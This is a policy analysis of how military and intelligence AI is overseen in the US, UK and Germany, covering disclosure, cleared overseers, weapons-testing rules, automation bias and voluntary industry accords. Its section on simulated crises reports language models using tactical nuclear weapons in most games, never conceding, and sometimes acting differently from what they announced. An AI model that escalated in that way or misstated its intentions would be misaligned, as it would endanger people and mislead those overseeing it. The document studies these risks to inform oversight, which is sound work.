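| Entry | What the Pentagon would publish | What is public for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
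| Parties | Developer, integrator, cloud provider and the office that signed | Developer and Pentagon office |
| Value | Ceiling and money committed so far | $200 million ceiling, about $2 million committed by March 2026 |
| Permitted uses | The governing clause and broad categories, such as logistics or target selection | "All lawful purposes", from a clause OpenAI released |
| Excluded uses | Full text of every limit, with changes | Clauses that OpenAI selected |
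| Testing body | Who tested the model, when, for which category of use, and whether it passed | The Pentagon blacked out the section on system oversight |
| Serious failures | Number and type, after a delay if necessary | No regular public count |

If the Pentagon published the first four entries within a month of signing, the public would usually see them before the leading model had changed. Failures may take longer to disclose, but an official who wanted more than, say, six months could be required to give an inspector general a written reason. "Serious" would also need a definition, or the count of serious failures would stay at zero. The definition could cover deaths, unlawful surveillance, and any case in which a model acted outside its task.

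Defence officials may object that an adversary could combine many harmless entries into a revealing picture. Broad categories reduce that risk, and for the few contracts whose existence is secret, the Pentagon could send the same record to cleared overseers. Companies may object that reports of failures would hurt their sales. The reports are partly meant to do that, because a buyer in another agency should know if a product has failed.

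The relatives in the hypothetical strike would have learned from such a record that the Pentagon used a particular developer's model to select targets, who had tested it and how often it had seriously failed. They would not have learned that a model had ranked their building, but a lawyer, a reporter or a member of Congress could then ask for the log of a specific strike instead of asking whether the military used AI at all.

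## Independent overseers with security clearance

Where secrecy about military and intelligence AI is justified, democracies usually delegate oversight to a trusted body with security clearance, which examines what the public cannot and reports as much as it safely can. For example, Horsley, the inspector-general who oversees New Zealand's two intelligence agencies, reviewed their use of AI and published an unclassified summary in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

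Readers cannot check such a summary against the secret files, so they have to decide whether to trust the overseer that wrote it. That trust is reasonable if politicians cannot dismiss the overseer for criticism, and the overseer can see every relevant file and employs people who understand the software. The overseer should also publish regular reports so that outsiders know what it examined and how often it objected. It needs the power to stop an unlawful activity or refer it to someone who can.

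### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are auditors and investigators inside US federal agencies, including the Pentagon and the main intelligence agencies. They can examine their agency's use of AI and demand documents from its contractors. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that military offices and contractors had not consistently applied basic security controls to the data in their AI projects.

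Inspectors general can recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department, but they can't order an agency to switch off a model. The defence secretary can block an inquiry into operations or intelligence on national security grounds, but must explain why to Congress.

Inspectors general have weak job protection. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

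Even after that, the Pentagon's office reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of a planned strike in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. He had declined to be interviewed, and he kept his job.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether US counterterrorism programmes respect privacy, so an AI tool falls within its remit mainly if an agency uses it against terrorism. The board's best-known work concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. The board's 2014 review confirmed much of what Edward Snowden had revealed, according to Reason's *Trump Is Trying To Fire Most of the White House's Civil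 Liberties* (2025).

The board can only advise. In 2023 a majority of its members recommended that agencies get a court's permission before reading Americans' messages in the Section 702 database. The Independent's *A key US government surveillance tool should face new limits* noted that the recommendation was not binding. Congress renewed the programme in 2024 without the requirement.

In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The board needs three members for a quorum. In *Watching the Watchers*, Hendrix (2025) quotes Williams as saying that staff could continue existing projects but the board could not officially open new ones.

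Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. According to Newsday, they argued that members whom the president can fire at will would be afraid to criticise the executive branch. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025). Two months later, the D.C. Circuit (2025) reasoned that courts harm the public interest when they wrongly shield a president's appointees from his supervision, and gave little weight to the board's lost quorum.

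The appeals judges later paused the case to await a Supreme Court decision on another dismissed official (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In November 2026, almost 22 months after the removals, a lawyer for the two removed members was still arguing before the D.C. Circuit that Congress had meant the board to be independent (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

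### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The surveillance court has more power, and its members have more job security. The chief justice picks its 11 judges from the federal courts for terms of up to seven years, and the president can't remove them. Every year the court reviews the rules on whom agencies may target under Section 702 and how their staff may search the data they collect. Its authority over AI is narrow, however. It could restrict a model that searches this data, but not one that profiles people from purchased location data.

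A recent dispute over search filters shows how software can allow searches that bypass the rules. Since 2024, FBI staff have needed approval, a written justification and a record each time they search for an American's communications. An FBI tool called the "participants filter" let agents narrow search results to particular people, who might include Americans, and the FBI did not originally treat this filtering as a separate search. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that searches made with the tool had not been properly counted. The FBI switched it off the next month and later restored a modified version, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați* (2026).

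On 17 March 2026 the court ruled against such filters more broadly but still authorised another year of surveillance. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites press reports that the judges ordered agencies to rebuild the filters and that the Justice Department appealed.

This matters for the reassuring statistics on Section 702. The privacy board's staff reported in 2026 that 98.5 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules, and that the total fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) presents these figures as a strong case for renewing the programme, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the filters let agencies keep searches out of both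 the audits and the annual count.

The critic has the better argument about past figures, because an audit of logged searches cannot find violations in unlogged ones. The FBI now records use of its filter as separate searches, so its newer figures should be more complete. But in October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI office that audits searches was understaffed. The inspector general also could not conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past".

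The public still cannot read the ruling. The law required the government to release it or a summary by 13 September, but two senators complained in late October that the government had done neither. Although the judges could order changes to the filters, they could not make officials meet that deadline.

Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but surveillance may continue until the court's approval expires in March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

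### Approval in advance in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, a minister and then a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve a warrant for the most intrusive surveillance before it takes effect. The commissioners work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Lord Leveson, whose office (IPCO) also inspects more than 600 public authorities. Commissioners serve three-year terms, and the prime minister generally can't remove one early without a vote of both houses of Parliament.

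IPCO has said more about AI than the US bodies have. In 2024 it said it would examine AI systems that help staff apply for surveillance powers, carry out surveillance, analyse the data or decide what to keep. These include off-the-shelf products and AI features in ordinary software, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). A general chatbot from a frontier developer could therefore be covered, but a military targeting model would not be unless it used data that the authorities had obtained with surveillance powers.

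The main questions in IPCO (2025) are whether AI lets authorities investigate more people and whether it changes how far they intrude on privacy. A panel of outside technical experts advises the commissioners and has joined inspections at MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

IPCO's funding and access to documents are weaker points. The government cut its budget by about 4 per cent for 2025–26, to £15.31 million, although requests for communications data had risen by 31.5 per cent since 2020. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any authority, and the commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

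IPCO's public report is also slow to appear. The 2024 report came out on 16 December 2025, 50 weeks after the year ended. The leading AI model typically changes about seven times in that time. The prime minister decides, after consulting IPCO, whether to leave anything out of the report.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the agencies' policies, spending and some past operations. The prime minister nominates its nine members and can remove passages from its reports, and ministers can withhold sensitive information from it. In 2007 the committee found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in extraordinary rendition, the secret transfer of prisoners to places where they risked torture. In 2018, after seeing far more documents, it found that the agencies had planned, agreed to or helped pay for renditions in about 30 cases. It ended that inquiry early because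 the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.

### Germany's binding control

Germany's Independent Control Council reviews certain surveillance orders by the foreign intelligence service, the BND, before they take effect. If the council does not confirm that an order is lawful, the order lapses. A parliamentary panel elects the council's six judicial members from Germany's highest courts for 12-year terms, which makes them harder to pressure than US inspectors general.

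As interface's *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf* points out, the council's remit covered only the BND's technical surveillance, so software that analysed reports from human informants would have fallen outside it. Reporter ohne Grenzen, the German section of Reporters Without Borders, says a draft law would greatly extend the council's jurisdiction but leave it too weakly equipped to make up for looser surveillance rules.

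Giving one overseer exclusive powers can also keep another from getting information it needs. Omnilex (2026) reproduces a court decision describing how Germany's data protection commissioner asked to see the BND's orders for certain operations. The BND refused, partly because it said only the council could review whether the orders were lawful. The commissioner, who was responsible for checking the resulting data file, would have had to do so without knowing what the orders permitted.

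### Why AI laws rarely help

General AI laws usually exclude national security, so they often do not cover what these bodies miss. The EU AI Act (2024) does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. The Act would apply to a police force's use of the same system for ordinary crime. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe still has duties concerning its commercial product, but these do not let a regulator inspect how an intelligence agency uses it.

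The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) does not require countries to apply its rules to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights. National defence is entirely outside the convention's scope.

Governments had a legal reason for the EU exclusion, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. They can also argue that a civilian regulator should not hold lists of intelligence targets. Both reasons support giving oversight to a national body with security clearance, but neither law creates one. In the United Kingdom, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill and a statutory oversight body. The government committed to neither in its November 2026 response, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

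### A model that searches intercepted messages

Suppose an agency lawfully holds ten million intercepted messages, of which 100 concern a planned attack. It wants to use a frontier developer's model to find them. In trials, the model catches 95 of every 100 relevant messages and wrongly flags one in every thousand others. It would therefore flag about 10,000 irrelevant messages along with 95 relevant ones. An analyst who spent two minutes on each would need about nine weeks to read them all.

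The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, offers useful questions for such a case. Why wouldn't a simpler search with fixed rules work? How much harm would missed messages and false alarms cause? Can people check the results as fast as the model produces them? Who decides when to test the model again? Will its results become training data for another model? The panel presents them as guidance, separate from the legal test and IPCO's policy.

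| | Before use | During use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Section 702 data) | The surveillance court approves the rules for searching | The agency logs searches for Americans, and the Justice Department audits the FBI's | An inspector general can investigate, and the privacy board can advise if it has a quorum |
| United Kingdom | A minister and a judicial commissioner approve the interception warrant | IPCO's inspectors can examine how staff use the model | Agencies report errors to IPCO, and people can complain to a special tribunal |
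| Germany (BND) | The council reviews the surveillance order | The council's staff can check how the BND handles the data | The council can object and report to the parliamentary panel |

The British tribunal helps people who could not sue in the United States, because they can bring a complaint without first proving that an agency intercepted their messages.

In all three countries, the advance approval covers the surveillance or the search rules, so the developer could probably replace the model without needing a new approval. A British interception warrant lasts six months and the US court's approval lasts a year, long enough for several new models to appear. An overseer could close this gap by requiring the agency to report each replacement and repeat its trials.

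The US system also has to decide what counts as a search. According to press accounts of the March ruling, narrowing results to one American's messages counts. But an analyst could ask the model who is helping the plotters, without naming anyone, and receive an American's messages in reply. It is unclear whether the analyst would need approval before asking. The ruling may address this, but the government has not published it.

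### Whether overseers come to share the agencies' outlook

Critics object that overseers who work in secret alongside an agency and hear mostly its side gradually adopt its view of what is necessary. The surveillance court's history supports this objection. From 2006, its judges heard only from the government and repeatedly approved bulk collection of phone records, which an ordinary appeals court rejected in 2015 after hearing both sides.

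Refusals are also rare. In 2024 the British commissioners refused one of 3,059 targeted interception warrants and eight of 3,036 warrants for hacking into devices, and approved all 27 bulk interception warrants. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* attributes the low numbers to careful applications and rigorous review. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, said that the commissioner was "no rubber stamp". But Jarvis is not a neutral witness, because IPCO inspects his department, and the refusal rate alone can't show whether the applicants are careful or the commissioners are lenient.

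Requests for changes are more informative than refusals. The British commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases in 2024, about seven for every application they refused. In most of those cases, the authority supplied enough information or revised its application. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner also approves some activities in advance. He rejected none of the 14 authorisations he reviewed in 2025, but he approved one only in part and made 33 critical or advisory remarks, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026). The US court's March ruling also shows that judges who approve a programme can still find serious fault with it.

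The case of an MI5 informer known as Agent X gives some support to both sides. MI5 gave false evidence about him to the High Court and the surveillance tribunal, which the BBC exposed using a reporter's records of his own dealings with MI5. IPCO then investigated, sent a secret version of its report to the prime minister, the home secretary and the courts on 6 July, and published an open version ten days later (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026). IPCO was willing to examine MI5's conduct in public, but it was a journalist who discovered that the evidence was false.

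Overseers of AI could also come to depend on the developers. OpenAI's offer of training and technical support would help public oversight bodies that lack specialists. But an inspector who learned about models mainly from their supplier might miss the same weaknesses the supplier missed. Former intelligence officers present a similar problem. They know where an agency keeps its records, but they may also accept its habits as normal. Computer Weekly reports that IPCO's technical panel includes former spies as well as academics.

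One remedy is to let an outsider with security clearance argue against the agency in secret. The US surveillance court can appoint a lawyer to do this. The Volokh Conspiracy describes how one such lawyer warned the court that using Section 702 data to vet travellers could expose Americans' identities. The government then accepted limits on what the National Security Agency shares. The writer thinks those limits may be excessive, but the judges at least heard the opposing case before approving the programme. The court can also appoint technical experts, who could test how a model searches before the judges approve the rules for using it.

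## Whether the systems are tested before armed forces rely on them

Since 1983, the Pentagon has had an office that checks whether new weapons work for the troops who will use them. General-purpose AI is harder to test than a missile, but in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half.

Tests can show whether a military AI system is safe in a fairly narrow sense. A system is safe in this sense if it does its task reliably, fails in ways its users can detect, resists enemy manipulation, and leaves people able to exercise judgement.

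Failures can be hard to detect when users rely on a system's own confidence score. An experimental Air Force program for spotting missiles did well in familiar conditions. When the conditions changed slightly, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence, according to a 2021 article in Defense One.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets similar goals for AI in national security. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, robustness as continuing to perform that way in other conditions, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. These definitions do not cover whether an officer has time to think before approving what the system suggests.

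An officer can also use a safe system unlawfully. A model might correctly find every radio mast in a city, but attacking the masts could still break the law of war if it would kill more civilians than the military gain could justify. A lawful attack can be unwise too, for instance if it brings another country into the war.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and rank possible targets.

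The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to both kinds, but the directive does not define it or require a person to approve each target. The Pentagon kept the phrase from the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks, while Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up an ambiguity.

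One practical reason to keep the phrase flexible is that the time available for a decision varies. A gun that defends a ship against missiles may have only seconds to fire, so the captain has to use her judgement earlier, when she decides whether to switch it on. An officer considering a strike on a building can often take longer.

The directive is more specific about design. It requires that operators be able to see what a weapon is doing and turn its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request more input.

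An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, must agree both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition before the weapon enters service. All these officials belong to the department that wants the weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic.

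The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. It does not apply to cyber tools or to systems that are not weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

An officer chose the building in the hypothetical strike, so the ranking software would at most be part of a semi-autonomous weapon and would not need senior approval. The Pentagon might also treat it as analysis software, which the directive does not cover. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

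Outsiders also cannot easily find out whether a weapon has gone through the review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on any particular system.

The Pentagon had to update the directive by 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether it met the deadline. NSPM-11 ordered the update and requires a review every year, but did not specify whether to tighten or loosen the rule on human judgement. A Senate committee has proposed writing a more detailed version of that rule into law.

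The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine suggests that the department expects to use more autonomous systems. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the revision, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate actions today. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

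### How operational testing works

Engineers first run developmental tests to see whether a system meets its specification. Later, operational tests show whether ordinary troops can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions.

The tester chooses a task and a measure of success, such as the share of enemy vehicles that a unit finds in one night. A typical unit then uses a fixed version of the system while an opposing team hides, jams signals and sets up decoys. For comparison, another unit may do the same task without the system. If the manufacturer later changes the system significantly, the tester repeats the relevant trials.

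Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The director approves test plans for major programmes and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

General-purpose models are poorly suited to this procedure. Testers can list the conditions likely to affect a missile because it has one main function. A model may be used to summarise intercepted messages, draft orders and rank targets on the same day, and its answer may change if a user rewords the request.

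Showing that serious mistakes are rare also takes many trials. Suppose testers want 95 per cent confidence that a model makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers on one kind of task. They would need about 3,000 trials without a serious mistake, because a model that failed 1 time in 1,000 on average would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If checking each answer took five minutes, one person would need 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

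The leading AI model typically changes after about seven weeks, and Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. Ten testers could finish those 3,000 trials in about three days, but would need six weeks to run as many for each of ten kinds of task. Even then, the results would apply only to conditions like those in the trials.

Directive 3000.09 requires testing after changes to a weapon's software, but this rule does not cover a general model unless the Pentagon classes it as part of a weapon. NSPM-11 slightly reduces the risk that troops will unknowingly use an untested version, because it tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a model without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also ordered officials to write standard testing methods by 3 October and to publish them "where appropriate".

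### Fewer testers and faster purchases

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said the office did redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

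Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove. The armed services do most of their own testing, but these changes leave fewer independent staff to check whether a service has properly tested what it buys.

In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once they were in service.

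Six of the ten officials said their teams had found risks in using the systems in operations. A team that looks for risks should find some, so this does not necessarily indicate a problem. Some projects were also at an early stage, and ten officials cannot represent every project. The staffing figures are clearer evidence of a problem. The division that helps teach staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026.

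The Pentagon's newest programme relies heavily on experience in the field. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic and autonomous systems to the armed forces. Project Agincourt aims to set it up by October 2027. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". The letter gave no start date for operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set further deadlines for the command.

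Combat is the most realistic test available, but soldiers and civilians suffer if a system fails. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that one task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A body that has to deploy systems quickly has a reason to judge them leniently.

The Pentagon is more cautious about AI in software development. In September it began requiring developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and have a person approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models and versions they used. A similar record for targeting tools would help an investigator reconstruct the ranking in the hypothetical strike.

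### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put three models in charge of fictional nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

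Models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. They never made a concession or surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked OpenAI's models to simulate the players. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference, which suggests that simulated players are a poor substitute for real ones.

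These games cannot show how likely nuclear war would be if a government consulted a model. No lives were at stake, and a model may have treated the crisis as a strategy game or a story. The researchers chose the rules and the list of actions, and they tested commercial models, which may behave differently from military versions. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used. The effect of the deadline still shows that a model that seems cautious in one version of a scenario may not be cautious in another. Testers should therefore try different levels of time pressure before a headquarters relies on a model's advice.

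### When people trust a machine too much

Requiring a person to approve a model's suggestion helps only if that person is willing to reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite good reason to doubt it.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied how a robot's advice affects people's decisions about whether to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then identified one from memory and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. Participants' first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final choices, made after hearing the robot, were right only about half the time.

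In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore make officers overconfident in a system.

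Neither experiment used a sample of serving officers making real decisions. Training and fear of killing the wrong people could make an officer more careful than a volunteer. But an officer may have less time. If the tool has usually been right before, she also has more reason to trust it than the participants had to trust a robot that gave random advice.

AI can also outperform military staff on some tasks. In an Air Force experiment that Breaking Defense described in September 2025, planning software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, though some would not have worked. Human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. In a later Air Force trial, evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best program's plans workable, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans. This result is promising, but it is weak evidence about planning software in general because it comes from the Air Force itself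 and covers only the best program.

### Why a 95 per cent accurate classifier can be mostly wrong

Suppose a program scans 100,000 objects in aerial images, and 1 in 1,000 is a real target. The program correctly labels 95 per cent of the targets and 95 per cent of the other objects.

| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects scanned | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Program raises an alert | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
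| Program raises no alert | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, or about 1.9 per cent, are for real targets. False alarms outnumber real targets because there are so many more ordinary objects to misidentify. If 1 in 10 objects were a target, about 68 per cent of the same program's alerts would be correct.

A second sensor with the same accuracy would help. If its errors were independent of the first sensor's, about 27 per cent of the objects that both flagged would be real targets. But a decoy could fool both sensors, and then the second alert would add little.

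Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure for buyers. A program that never raised an alert would be 99.9 per cent accurate here but would miss every target. An officer needs to know how many alerts are likely to be correct where she is working, and testers can estimate this only if their trials contain a realistic mix of targets and other objects.

### What is known about AI in the Iran war

Planning support includes scheduling flights and summarising reports. Target selection means deciding whom or what to attack. Software that proposes a list of targets falls between the two, because it influences a commander's choice without making it.

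| Use of AI | What sources report about 2026 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Transportation Command used AI to summarise aircraft and cargo movements | An official's account, without independent confirmation |
| Analysing data | Central Command said AI tools sifted large amounts of data for commanders | Official confirmation, with few details |
| Suggesting and ranking targets | Claude, working within Maven, suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them | A Washington Post report that cited anonymous sources |
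| Selecting and attacking targets without a human decision | The Pentagon denies that its AI does this | An official denial that outsiders cannot check |

There is good evidence that the military used AI in planning. Press reports that a model also helped identify targets are credible, but they do not show how often officers rejected its suggestions or how carefully they checked them. Central Command said that people would always make the final decision to shoot, but that could be true even if an officer spent only a few seconds on each suggestion.

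It is not publicly known whether AI played any part in the strike that killed schoolchildren in the Iranian city of Minab, so the deaths are not evidence that a model failed. An investigation would have to look for mistakes in older intelligence and human planning as well as in software.

On 25 June the Pentagon announced more AI tools for managing battles, supporting decisions and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reports. The Pentagon could support that promise by publishing how often officers override the tools and how much time they have to do so.

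### Lives lost to delay and to untested tools

Officials who want faster approval argue that soldiers die while they wait for equipment. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so a base without a good defence against them is in serious danger.

Delays in supplying equipment have cost lives before. In February 2005, US marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles that could better withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles a top priority until 2007, and bombs killed many troops in the meantime.

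Hegseth applied this argument to counter-drone systems in a memo of 28 September 2026. Commanders must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials may issue temporary approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, and the armed services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

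Much of this is sensible. Two services should not have to run the same trial on the same jammer. But it is hard to tell whether a software update is "material" without testing it, because a small change to a model can affect its behaviour in unexpected ways.

Mistakes by automated weapons have also killed people. In 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The Patriot had been tested for years. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that problems in identifying friendly aircraft had already appeared in many training exercises, but they had not been fixed.

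A rough calculation shows when a trial is worth the delay. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a group of bases, and a new jammer would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying the jammer for a month-long trial would then lead to one more death. But suppose the jammer might also have a hidden fault that would kill 20 people before anyone noticed, and that the trial would reliably find it. Testing first would then save lives on average if the chance of such a fault were above 5 per cent.

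A jammer that only blocks drones' radio signals may have well below a 5 per cent chance of such a fault, so a temporary approval could be the safer choice. A tool that ranks buildings for attack is harder to justify as urgent, and its mistakes are more likely to kill civilians, whom the argument about soldiers' lives doesn't consider. A commander could run that tool for a few weeks without acting on its rankings and count how often it put a shelter at the top of the list.

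## Voluntary commitments, government testing and outside audits

Before soldiers use a model, its developer or a government can check whether it would help someone attack a bank or might break into computers without being told to. In 2026 the US government relied mainly on the companies' cooperation for such checks. But in June it also imposed export controls on Anthropic, and two of the company's models were off the market for nearly three weeks.

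Companies and officials use words such as "commitment", "testing" and "audit" loosely. The arrangements these words describe differ in who checks the company, what standard the checker applies and what happens if the company fails.

| | Who checks | Against what standard | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The company, or nobody | The company's own words | Embarrassment, unless some other law applies |
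| Evaluation | A tester, such as a government laboratory | Questions the tester chooses, often without a pass mark | A report, after which the company decides what to do |
| Audit | An outsider with access to records and staff | A standard that someone wrote beforehand | A critical report, on which others can act |
| Licence | A public authority | Conditions set in law | The company may not sell the product |

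The boundaries between these forms of oversight can shift in practice. An evaluation becomes more like a licence if officials can block a release because of the result. An audit provides little more assurance than a promise if the company writes the standard, pays the auditor and keeps the report private.

### What six companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

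1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

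The first two layers are promises. The third is a narrow audit, in which the auditor only has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The Accord sends the auditor's findings to the board but does not commit the company to publishing them.

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law "over time". They were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

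On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set dates for the next steps (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in February who a company's auditor is and whether the committee has met. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor that helped write those standards would be judging its own advice.

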